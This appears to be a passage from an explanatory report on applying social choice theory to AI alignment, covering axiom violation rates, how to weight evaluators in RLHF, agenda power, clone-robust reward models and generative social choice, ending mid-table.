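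Finally, election law fixes the rule in advance and a court can enforce it, whereas an AI developer writes the rule for its own system and may change it or disregard the result. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the developer from the stakeholders because it ultimately decides what the rule is. Legitimacy and auditability, which election law partly secures for voters, therefore have to become criteria in their own right, as does people having any influence at all. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity, since it treats everyone equally. They would add at least the participation axiom, under which taking part never leaves a person worse off.

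### Counting how often a system breaks an axiom

Voting theorists normally ask whether a rule always satisfies an axiom. Bachmann and colleagues consider this an unreasonable standard for a system as complex and variable as a language model, and propose counting how often the system violates each axiom. To test participation, for instance, a developer would take a set of prompts with the stakeholders' stated preferences, run the system with and without each person's input, and count how often the person likes the response at least as much when they take part. A thousand prompts with ten stakeholders each would give 10,000 checks.

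Unanimity, Pareto efficiency and the majority axiom require a different test, because they concern every other response the system could have given. Nobody can check all of those responses, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

One is to sample alternatives. The developer takes the system's response, draws other possible responses at random and counts how often the axiom says that the alternative should have ruled out the response. The 21-voter election from earlier shows what this would measure for the majority axiom if the three alternatives were equally likely to be drawn:

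| Response given | Alternatives that a majority prefers | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| C, the Condorcet winner | None | 0% |
| B, the Borda winner | C | 33% |
| A, the plurality winner | B, C and D | 100% |

The rates distinguish the Borda winner, which loses one contest narrowly, from the plurality winner, which loses all of them, but they don't show how close the Borda winner's loss was. For the 23 voters with a majority cycle, the rate is 50 percent whichever answer the system gives, so a rate above zero doesn't always mean that a better answer was available.

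The weakness of sampling is that the measured violation rate depends on which alternatives are sampled. If the model almost never writes C, the test will almost never find a violation in B. Bachmann and colleagues warn that the method needs a very good understanding of the possible responses, since it can miss better ones even when they are fairly common. They suggest that stakeholders could propose alternatives.

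The other shortcut, which they consider more practical, is to compare the response with the one the system gives without anyone's input. If people prefer the version without their input, something has clearly gone wrong. This test needs only one extra response per prompt, but it sets a low standard. In the 21-voter example, suppose the system would say A without any input. Every other answer beats A, so the system would pass by answering B, C or D.

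A system that always gave the same response to a prompt, whatever people wanted, would also pass this test and the participation test, because the two versions compared would be identical. These measures therefore need to be paired with a check that people's input changes the response at all. Conversely, a system that ignores its users but words its answers differently each time will sometimes seem to make them worse off by chance, so a developer would have to run it repeatedly on the same input to measure that effect.

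The tests also depend on knowing which response each stakeholder prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect people to supply something simpler, such as a short description of what they want, and a reward model or similar method to infer their preferences from it. Some of the violations counted would then result from errors in that inference. They also acknowledge that violation rates would depend heavily on the prompts tested. They propose the measure but do not try it, and they list benchmarks among future work.

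Voting research offers some evidence that it is worth measuring how often a rule violates axioms. An and Du describe a 2025 study by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, who estimated this for committee election rules on artificial and real voting data. The study suggests that well-regarded rules may violate desirable axioms frequently on realistic data, and that a neural network can learn a rule that violates them less often for a given population. For a developer choosing between two imperfect rules, this frequency may matter more than a proof that a rule can fail, which doesn't show how often it will.

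An and Du also describe work from 2024 by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who trained neural networks to imitate known voting rules. The networks could predict a rule's winners accurately and still break the axioms that define it, especially on ballots unlike those in training. An and Du suggest this happens partly because many axioms apply only to rare combinations of ballots, which may never appear in training. A random sample of prompts can also miss rare cases, so a low violation rate on everyday requests is weak evidence about unusual ones. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that adding training data chosen to illustrate an axiom did not reliably fix the problem. Training the networks directly to satisfy the axioms worked better, and produced rules that could differ substantially from any that voting theorists had named.

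## Should every person's judgment count equally?

Anonymity forbids giving one person's vote more weight than another's. This is one reason Conitzer et al. and Bachmann et al. question whether it suits AI. People who want unequal weights usually appeal to expertise (some people know more about the question), stake (some have more to gain or lose from the answer) or affectedness (the system acts on some people and not on others). Training data also contains unequal weights that nobody argued for, because some evaluators submit more comparisons than others.

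### The case for equal weight

The main argument for counting everyone's judgment equally, a property called anonymity, is political equality. When a decision binds a group, each member has an equal claim to a say in it, and giving some members half a vote implies that they matter less. This argument applies to a chatbot to the extent that its behavior resembles a shared rule. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another more easily than a citizen can change countries, so the claim is weaker than it is for laws. The claim is stronger when a school or government office chooses the system for people, or when all the competing systems learned from similar evaluators.

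Unequal weights also raise a practical problem, because someone has to rank people and those at the bottom will dispute the ranking. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes, and states in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. Defenders of both schemes claimed to be measuring competence. A company that ranked its evaluators or users would face the same suspicion, and it also has a commercial interest in the result.

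Neither argument settles whom to include. A rule can satisfy anonymity by counting the judgments of 40 contractors equally while millions of users have no vote. Bachmann and colleagues note that a system that ignores everyone can satisfy it too. They also object that people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration, which anonymity forbids.

### Weighting by expertise

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 how much each vote should count when a group chooses between two answers and exactly one is correct. If a voter is right with probability p, the best weight is

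log(p/(1 − p)).

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes.
2. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds on the answer they choose by p/(1 − p). A voter who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies them by 9, and one who is right 60 percent of the time by 1.5.
3. If voters make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the group should add up the weights on each side and choose the larger total.

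A voter who is right 90 percent of the time therefore gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. The 90 percent voter outweighs five 60 percent voters, whose weights total 2.03, but not six, whose weights total 2.43. The 90 percent voter is still right 54 percent of the time when five 60 percent voters all disagree, but only 44 percent of the time when six do.

The weights above can make a group much more accurate. If one voter is right 90 percent of the time and four others are right 60 percent of the time, equal voting gives the right answer about 79 percent of the time. With the weights, the group always follows the strongest voter, so it is right 90 percent of the time. If everyone is equally reliable and better than chance, all the weights are equal and simple majority voting is the best rule. So on a factual question, anonymity is the right choice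 when nobody knows who is more reliable.

The formula assumes that the group knows each p, and errors in p can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the voter thought to be right 90 percent of the time is really right only 70 percent of the time. The correct weight for that voter falls to 0.85, about the combined weight of two of the weaker voters. If the group keeps the weight of 2.20, it will be right 70 percent of the time, slightly less than the 72 percent it would get from equal voting.

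It also assumes that errors are independent. If six evaluators formed their view from the same article, their six votes carry little more evidence than one, and the stronger voter should prevail. Conitzer and colleagues mention such dependence as a possible reason to break anonymity, since evaluators who influence each other do not provide separate evidence.

The formula's most important assumption is that the question has a correct answer. We can find that an evaluator is right about drug interactions 90 percent of the time because someone can check the answers. It is hard to say what that figure would mean when the question is whether a chatbot should argue for a view on assisted dying. A doctor knows more than most people about prognosis and pain relief, but that does not make the doctor more likely to be right about whether someone should be allowed to choose death. Some philosophers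 think that moral questions have correct answers. If they are right, the formula could apply in principle, but there would still be no agreed way to measure anyone's p.

On value questions, agreement with the majority is a poor substitute for accuracy when weighting evaluators. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators lean one way on a set of political questions, 40 lean the other way, and each person votes with their own side 90 percent of the time. Members of the larger group will agree with the overall majority about 90 percent of the time, and members of the smaller group about 10 percent. The log-odds formula then gives each member of the larger group a weight of 2.20 and each member of the smaller group a weight of −2.20, which means it counts a minority member's vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

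Bachmann and colleagues report that projects that combine several people's labels sometimes reweight them by estimated reliability. They connect this practice to epistemic voting, which assumes there is a correct answer to find. Many chatbot requests involve both facts and values. A developer could ask specialists whether an answer about assisted dying is accurate and ask everyone whether it is fair, then weight only the first set by expertise. In Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph, by contrast, experts' values rose without preset weights.

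Expertise can also come from experience. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a member of the LGBTQ+ community may know more about transphobic comments than the general population does. Such a person may recognize that a comment contains a coded insult, a matter of fact that others may miss. But they also have more at stake in whether a website removes the comment, and these two reasons for giving their judgment extra weight are hard to separate in practice.

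### Weighting by stake and affectedness

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Under this principle, people should have equal votes only when their stakes are equal. The principle also explains why some decisions belong to one person. For example, how a chatbot addresses you in a private conversation matters a great deal to you and hardly at all to anyone else, so you should have nearly all the power over it.

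When there are two options, weighting by stake means giving each person a weight equal to how much better off they would be with their preferred option than with the other. The weighted majority then always favors the option with the greater total benefit, because the weighted votes on each side add up to what those people stand to gain. In the college-advice example, the low-income minority would therefore win if its members together had more at stake than the majority.

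Giving more weight to people with more at stake requires a way to measure stakes. If people report their own, they can gain by exaggerating. If the developer estimates them, it can favor the customers it most wants to keep. Willingness to pay is easier to observe, but using it would give rich people more influence over questions that matter just as much to poor people.

Some disagreements about who has the greatest stake in a question are disagreements about values. When a chatbot answers questions about abortion, for example, someone who thinks the issue is mainly about women's control over their bodies will say that women have the greatest stake, while someone who thinks a fetus has a right to life will say that fetuses do, even though they cannot vote. In such cases, whoever weights votes by stake must take a side on the issue before the vote begins.

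Whether a system affects someone may decide whether that person gets a vote at all. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and note that small children and animals might need representatives. Bachmann and colleagues also include people who are not customers, and often the public at large. A chatbot can affect people who don't use it, for instance if their landlord or doctor relies on its advice. Anonymity among users, which counts every user's judgment equally, gives these people no weight.

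Bachmann and colleagues add that the right weights may differ between stages of development. They want people to settle the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments cannot override public input. The council would need its own voting rule, but equal votes are easier to defend there because the members are deciding how to treat classes of people in general. For example, members with equal votes could reasonably decide to give patients more say over medical answers.

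### The weights already in the training data

Whether a rule is anonymous depends on whom it counts as a voter. Bachmann and colleagues say anonymity forbids weighting countries by population. That is true if the countries are the voters, but the same weights would give each citizen an equal share. Similarly, the usual training loss for reward models adds up comparisons, so it treats comparisons anonymously but gives more weight to people who supply more of them.

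Suppose ten evaluators compare frank answers with cautious ones. Nine prefer the cautious answers and submit 100 comparisons each, while the tenth prefers the frank ones and submits 1,000. The frank answers win 1,000 of the 1,900 comparisons, or 53 percent, so the reward model gives them the higher score even though nine of the ten evaluators prefer the cautious ones. If training pushes hard towards high scores (β = 10) and the base model gives the two kinds of answer equally often, the chatbot will be frank 74 percent of the time.

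The correction is easy if the developer recorded who made each comparison. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its evaluator submitted gives every person a total weight of one. The frank answers then get 10 percent of the weighted votes. The reweighting equalizes people's influence over the whole dataset but not on each question, because one evaluator may have judged most of the prompts about religion and none about medicine.

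*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how these weights affect the finished model by comparing RLHF with a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one evaluator at random, with chances proportional to how many labels each gave on that question, and that evaluator chooses the answer. The paper proves that each person's average benefit is the same under RLHF as under the lottery. The proof assumes that each person values a response as a weighted sum of its features, with their own weight for each feature, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. It also assumes that the model gives answers in the proportions the reward model predicts, which corresponds to β = 1.

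The lottery ignores how much each person has at stake. The paper proves that it can lose almost all of the achievable total benefit, whatever chances it gives each person, when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. The researchers did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot responses. This is somewhat reassuring, but the data would not include a minority that nobody recruited.

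Recruitment also affects how much each group's judgments count. If a group makes up 30 percent of a chatbot's users but supplies only 10 percent of the comparisons, each of its comparisons needs three times its original share of the total weight to match the group's share of users. If the group has only five of the 50 evaluators, and all 50 do equal amounts of work, each of the five then carries 6 percent of the total weight instead of 2 percent. The result is fairer to users but depends heavily on whether those five people are typical of their group.

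Developers can make such corrections only if they know who the evaluators are. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links ratings of chatbot conversations to profiles of the 1,500 people from 75 countries who gave them. Without such records, some people's judgments still count more than others', but developers can't tell whose.

One argument for unequal weights is that people who contribute more should have more say, as shareholders do. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which studies AI systems built out of models that many people contribute, notes that such a system could weight its decisions by contribution. It suggests measuring contribution by a model's effect on the outcome, for example with the Shapley value, which averages how much a model adds when it joins every possible combination of the others. The paper proposes the Shapley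 value mainly for dividing revenue, and stresses that it does not implement collective governance. This measure would not justify weighting people by the number of comparisons they submit, as RLHF does, because an evaluator who submits ten times as many does not necessarily improve the model ten times as much. Improving a model also does not obviously entitle anyone to more influence over how it answers other people's questions about politics.

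### Voting shares at a food charity

Some projects have set their weights openly. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations that distribute it. An algorithm would recommend where each donation should go. Participants chose between two possible recipients at a time, which differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and the time since their last donation. The researchers fitted a model of each person's choices, and participants could use that model or write their own scoring rule. For each new donation, everyone's model ranks the eligible organizations and the Borda count combines the rankings.

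Lee and colleagues then asked participants whether everyone should have equal weight, and report that all but one thought weight should depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged the shares participants proposed and divided each group's share equally among its members. The table shows the result for the 23 models in the final algorithm.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model | Group's share if all models were equal |
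|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

One staff member therefore had as much weight as five recipient organizations or eight donors. Participants wanted staff to have the most because staff knew the whole operation, which is an argument from expertise. Participants, including donors, gave donors the least because donors have no further part once the food leaves their building, which is closer to an argument for weighting people by how much the decisions affect them.

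The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know where the food comes from and so could not judge the trade-offs from experience, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. The decision was practical, but it excluded the people with perhaps the greatest stake because they lacked knowledge. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit minority participants directly in their next step.

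*WeBuildAI* then reports a simulation on 1,760 past donations. The algorithm spread donations more evenly than the charity's human dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organization receives the same number and 100 when one receives them all, fell from 68 to 42. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent instead of 18.3 percent, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The paper does not compare these results with an equal-weight version, so they are not evidence that the chosen weights were better than equal ones.

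The weights may have made less difference here than they would for a chatbot. *Algorithmic Impact* reanalyzed preferences from the same project and found that participants mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but differed over how much. In the paper's data on chatbot responses, people disagreed even about whether a feature should count for or against. But staff in the food project put more emphasis on travel time than other groups did, and one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little its staff cared about the factors most important to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

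### Seats on a simulated jury

Gordon and colleagues let a developer set weights by choosing a jury. Their example is a classifier that detects toxic comments, trained on 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from a pool of 17,280 people. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 36 percent of the time. The usual approach keeps only the majority's label.

Jury learning works in four steps:

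1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate any comment, using that person's past ratings and recorded characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. The developer fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for example six women and six men.
3. For each new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
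4. It returns the median of those averages, and shows how often differently drawn juries would have reached another verdict.

Allocating seats to groups gives people's judgments different weights. If a group makes up 5 percent of the annotators and gets three of the 12 seats, each member has about six times as much influence as someone outside it. The system draws people at random within the group, so its members count equally. The developer can also change the allocation by topic, for example by reserving four seats for women when a comment appears under an article on women's issues.

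When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, the juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the dataset would have. This changed the classifier's verdict on 14 percent of comments. The moderators' weights therefore differed from those implicit in the data, and the difference had a substantial effect. The experiment could not settle whether the new verdicts were better, because that depends on whose judgment should count.

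The method has two weaknesses. First, the jurors are predictions of people, and on a five-point scale the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average. A standard model that ignores who is judging was off by 1.05 points, but 0.62 is still a sizable error when the system speaks for someone. Second, nothing in the method stops a developer from filling all 12 seats with people who share the developer's views. Gordon and colleagues describe the method as progress in the hands of a well-intentioned actor, and in their own scenario a site owner agrees on the jury with members of her community.

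Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots. They would give the reward model a description of the evaluator along with the response, so that it predicts how that kind of person would rate the response. The developer would then run the model on descriptions that represent the whole affected population and combine the predicted ratings by a stated rule. The number of comparisons each evaluator submitted would affect how accurately the model predicts the ratings of their kind of person, but not how much those ratings count.

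### Priority for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a separate reward model for each group of people and trains one language model to make the lowest average reward of any group as high as possible, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. No group's judgments get a fixed weight. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how well its worst-off member does.

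The college-advice chatbot shows how this differs from weighting by stake. Suppose its two possible answers are worth the following to each kind of student:

| Answer | High-income student | Low-income student |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the Pell Grant | 10 | 2 |
| Mentions the Pell Grant | 9 | 10 |

Maximizing total benefit favors mentioning the grant only if more than a ninth of the students have low incomes. The max-min rule favors mentioning it even if very few do, because the worst-off group gets 9 with the grant information and 2 without it. This seems right for a chatbot that advises on financial aid. But the same rule would lower everyone else from 10 to 3 to raise one small group from 2 to 2.1, and few people would accept that.

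A rule that protects the worst-off individual is anonymous, because swapping two people's preferences leaves the lowest benefit unchanged. It gives extra weight to whoever is doing badly. A rule that instead protects the worst-off group counts a group of ten people as much as a group of ten million, and its result depends on how the developer drew the groups.

It also requires comparing benefits between groups, which ordinary reward scores do not support because pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could make another group the worst-off. *Algorithmic Impact* addresses this by measuring each person's benefit relative to a random choice between the two answers, which gives everyone the same zero point. This method still assumes that the sizes of people's benefits are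 comparable.

The same paper offers a less extreme version, in which the developer maximizes total benefit but guarantees each person a minimum. It proves that this is equivalent to ordinary weighted voting over benefits, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the minimum is zero, nobody does worse than they would under random answers.

The researchers tested a guaranteed minimum benefit for each person, using chatbot preferences estimated from 2,387 people's choices between responses. Without a minimum, some people did worse than they would have with random answers, both when the model maximized total benefit and when it followed standard RLHF. With a minimum, nobody fell below the chosen level, but the average benefit fell, and higher minimums lowered it further. Meeting the minimum for a small number of people caused most of this loss. Political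 equality doesn't determine whether to accept the loss, since people with equal votes on the minimum could still disagree about how much the majority should give up for those few.

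## Can a rule treat options alike when an AI writes them?

A voting rule can easily satisfy neutrality, the equal treatment of options, but it can choose only among the options on its list. If a list of answers about assisted dying doesn't include one that explains the law and suggests talking to a doctor, such an answer can't win, even if most people would have preferred it to those on the list. So a neutral rule doesn't guarantee a fair list, and in RLHF the list depends on what the language model tends to write.

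### Agenda power

In political science, agenda power means control over what people vote on and in what order. The 23 voters, whose majority preferences form a cycle, show how much it can matter. Suppose they first vote between two options, and the winner then faces the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

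Whoever chooses the order chooses the result, even though each vote is an ordinary majority vote between two options.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this power can be almost unlimited. He treated options as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of defense spending, and assumed that each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Usually, every point in such a space loses a majority vote to some other point. A chair can then find a series of majority votes that leads from any point to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. This requires that voters vote honestly at each step without looking ahead, and that the chair know their preferences.

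For example, Ann, Ben and Carol start with an almost equal split of 100 dollars, 34 for Ann and 33 each for the others. The chair first proposes 60 for Ann, nothing for Ben and 40 for Carol. Ann and Carol would both gain, so they vote for it. The chair then proposes 98 for Ann and 1 each for the others. Ann votes for it, and so does Ben, who would otherwise get nothing. After two honest majority votes, Ben and Carol have 1 dollar each instead of 33.

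In RLHF, the closest equivalent to a chair's control over the sequence of votes is control over which options exist. McKelvey's theorem doesn't apply directly, because evaluators don't vote in such a sequence. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose an intermediate option, even if one would have had far more support.

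A language model can narrow the list in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gives a cautious answer to nearly every medical question. Evaluators will then compare one cautious answer with another, and the reward model will learn which kind of caution they prefer. If they would have preferred a direct answer, the data won't show it, because nobody offered them one. The model's habits also have a wider effect than a chair's choices in one meeting, because they affect every prompt for which the model writes the responses. The same concern applies to Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in which a model drafts group statements for people to rank.

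### How often the model writes each answer

Even if the list includes every kind of answer, the result depends on how often each appears. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, so the scores change when the model writes some answers more often, even if people's judgments stay the same.

Suppose the 23-voter example also includes an exact copy of C, the answer that declines to discuss assisted dying. Nobody can prefer one copy to the other, so each gets half of the 23 votes in the contest between them.

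| Option | Points with A, B and C | Points after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 28 |
| B | 24 | 37 |
| C | 25 | 36.5 |
| Copy of C | – | 36.5 |

B now wins because it gains 13 points from the 13 voters who prefer it to the new copy, while C gains 11.5 from its tie with the copy.

More generally, suppose the model writes A in a share a of its responses. Against A, C gets 15 votes and B gets 11. Against B or C, counting an answer's contest with itself as a tie, B always gets 1.5 votes more than C. B's average lead over C is therefore

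1.5 × (1 − a) − 4 × a = 1.5 − 5.5a

votes out of 23. B wins if A makes up less than 3/11 of the responses, or about 27 percent, and C wins if A makes up more. With three equally common answers, A's share is 33 percent. Adding a copy of C cuts it to 25 percent, and so would adding a copy of B.

The right mix can even make A win. The table shows each answer's average win rate against a response that the model might write.

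| Share of responses that are A, B and C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 45.7% | 51.4% | **52.9%** |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 42.9% | **52.7%** | 52.2% |
| 25%, 70%, 5% | **50.8%** | 49.8% | 49.2% |

In the last row, the model gives answer B, which sets out both sides of the argument, 70 percent of the time, and answer A, which argues for one view, wins. When B is this common, an answer's score depends mostly on how it does against B, and only A beats B. The differences between the win rates are small, but a high β magnifies them, and the base model's own probabilities then influence the result a second time.

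### Clones

Voting theorists have long worried about nearly identical candidates. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, where 52 percent prefer the Chinese one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, so each floor gets 26 percent of the first-place votes, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality rule with 48 percent.

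In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion, independence of clones, that rules this out. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of clones as options that every voter ranks next to each other. A rule meets the criterion if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular option outside it wins. The rule may still change its choice between the two floors.

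Splitting an option hurts it under plurality rule but can help it under the Borda count. Suppose only 48 of 100 people prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one, and everyone likes the Chinese restaurant's ground floor better than its upper floor. With two options, the Indian restaurant wins by 52 points to 48. If the floors count separately, the ground floor gets 100 points against the upper floor and 48 against the Indian restaurant, for a total of 148. The Indian restaurant gets 52 points against each floor, for a total of 104, so the ground floor wins even though most people prefer the Indian restaurant.

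The same thing can happen with the 23 voters. If they all ranked the copy of C just below the original, perhaps because the copy had a typing error, C would beat B by 48 points to 37. If they ranked the two as tied, C would lose by half a point. Neither copy gives a developer any new information about whether people want the chatbot to discuss assisted dying.

Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs are independent of clones, so if every voter ranks the copy next to C, instant runoff still elects A and Ranked Pairs still elects B.

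#### Adding options on purpose

Berker and colleagues treat independence of clones as protection against strategic nomination, which means entering or withdrawing candidates to change the result. Tideman recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Similar candidates can also change a result when nobody planned it. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary and ran as an independent. He and the Republican nominee together won about 60 percent of the vote, but the Democrat won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519.

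Copying a text takes less effort than nominating a political candidate. Berker and colleagues point out that a group voting on drafts of its guiding principles could easily receive a near-duplicate of one draft. A company could also enter a second, slightly altered version of its model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. If a developer invites the public to propose principles for a constitution and combines the votes with a rule that is sensitive to clones, a few people could affect the outcome by submitting many versions of one principle.

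Independence of clones doesn't ensure that the best clone wins. In an example from Berker and colleagues, 12 voters choose among two clones, a₁ and a₂, and two other candidates. Nine of the 12 prefer a₂ to a₁, but instant runoff elects a₁ because a₂ has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated first. A chatbot could similarly give the right kind of answer in its less popular wording.

Composition consistency, a stronger axiom, requires a rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best member of that set. Berker and colleagues identify a variant of Ranked Pairs that satisfies it and show how to modify any neutral rule so that it does too. They also prove that no anonymous rule that returns a ranking can satisfy the corresponding axiom for rankings, though they discuss ways around this. The result is relevant to reward models because scoring every response amounts to ranking them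 all.

### Training that is robust to near-copies

Halpern and colleagues explain that language models naturally produce near-copies because their responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer. The same answer comes back reworded, reordered or lengthened. The number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, and may have nothing to do with what people want. Developers can easily remove exact copies but have more trouble removing paraphrases.

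Tideman's definition doesn't help much with paraphrases. Evaluators notice small differences, and if even one of them ranks another answer between two paraphrases, the two no longer count as clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define clones by distance. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any list of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of one already on the list

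- gives the two neighbors scores that differ by at most δ, and
- changes the score of every response already on the list by at most δ.

This definition is stricter than independence of clones because all the scores must stay nearly the same, not just the winner. It also assumes that the recorded choices match the true shares of evaluators who prefer each response.

Standard reward-model fitting fails this test, as Procaccia and colleagues prove. They fix it by giving each response a weight that reflects how different it is from the others:

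1. Take the space of all possible responses and divide it into regions, where each region contains the points closer to one listed response than to any other.
2. Give each response a weight w equal to its region's share of the whole space.
3. Multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, w(x) × w(y), and then fit the scores as usual. (The usual penalty on large scores also gets each response's weight.)

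In their example, the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the listed responses sit at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original together have a weight of 0.42, about as much as the original had alone.

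The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones if no one feels very differently about two responses that lie close together. For the 23 voters, suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the weight. If someone then copies C, the two versions share its third, and C keeps its lead over B.

That result assumes equal regions, which nothing guarantees. The weighted fit uses A's weight where the earlier formula used the share of responses that are A. If the embedding gives A's region less than 27 percent of the space, B wins even if nobody adds a copy. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee holds only for a particular embedding, distance measure and definition of the whole space. A developer who uses the weighted fit no longer needs to look for duplicates, but has to decide when two responses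 count as close, and that decision can change the winner.

The assumption that opinions change gradually can also fail. Two answers about a drug may differ by one digit in the dose, so an embedding could place them very close together even though one is safe and the other dangerous. Evaluators would then disagree strongly with the weighting. The theorem also doesn't specify how small ε must be for a real list, so a developer can't tell from it whether a given paraphrase is close enough for the guarantee to apply.

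Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played the evaluators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the scores for all three topics hardly changed. The researchers say they built the data to show the problem and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct groups. The test shows that near-copies can change which answer a reward model prefers, but not how often they do so in practice.

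Their theory also requires many comparisons between every pair of responses. In real training, a model often writes new responses for each comparison, so each response appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option.

A reward model that scores all responses with shared parameters creates another difficulty. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the model as having limited capacity to fit the data, and more of that capacity can go to kinds of comparison that are more common. Extra copies of one answer could then distort the scores of unrelated answers. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest controlling which comparisons go into the data, and find some theoretical support for this in an idealized case.

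Maximal lotteries are another possible remedy. They pick an option at random, using a set of probabilities that no other set beats in majority comparison on average. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones don't affect them but that approximate clones can, however close they are to the original. Suppose 50.1 percent of people prefer answer Y to answer X, so the lottery always gives Y. Someone then adds a slightly better paraphrase of X, which 50.1 percent prefer to X and 50.1 percent prefer to Y. The paraphrase is now the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always gives it instead of Y, even though changing a few words of X changed the opinions of only a fraction of a percent of people.

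### Choosing from every possible statement

All these methods correct the way a rule treats a list that already exists. Fish and colleagues try to remove the need for a list. Their method, generative social choice, treats every sensible statement on a topic as a candidate, including statements that nobody has written yet. It then looks for a small set of statements that represents the participants. It reaches the candidates through two kinds of request to a language model:

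- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement, based on what that person has written.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that satisfies a given number of people in a group as well as possible, judged by the least satisfied of them.

Suppose 100 people want five statements. Each statement should represent 20 of them, and the method works as follows:

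1. A generative query produces the statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible.
2. Discriminative queries find the 20 people who would rate it highest. The method assigns them to that statement and sets them aside.
3. The method repeats the first two steps with the remaining people until it has five statements.

If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the result satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation. For 100 people and five statements, the axiom requires a way to assign 20 people to each statement so that no group is neglected. A neglected group is 20 or more people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, such as "excellent", but who all rate the statements they were assigned below that level. This directly addresses agenda power because the other statement can be any possible statement. Leaving out a position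 that 20 people strongly share violates the axiom, even if nobody had listed that position.

Fish and colleagues tried the method with 100 US residents who wrote at length about abortion, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the queries. They then asked 100 other residents to rate the five statements it produced, matched each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement, and compared the result with five statements GPT-4o wrote when given all the responses at once.

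| | Generative social choice | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
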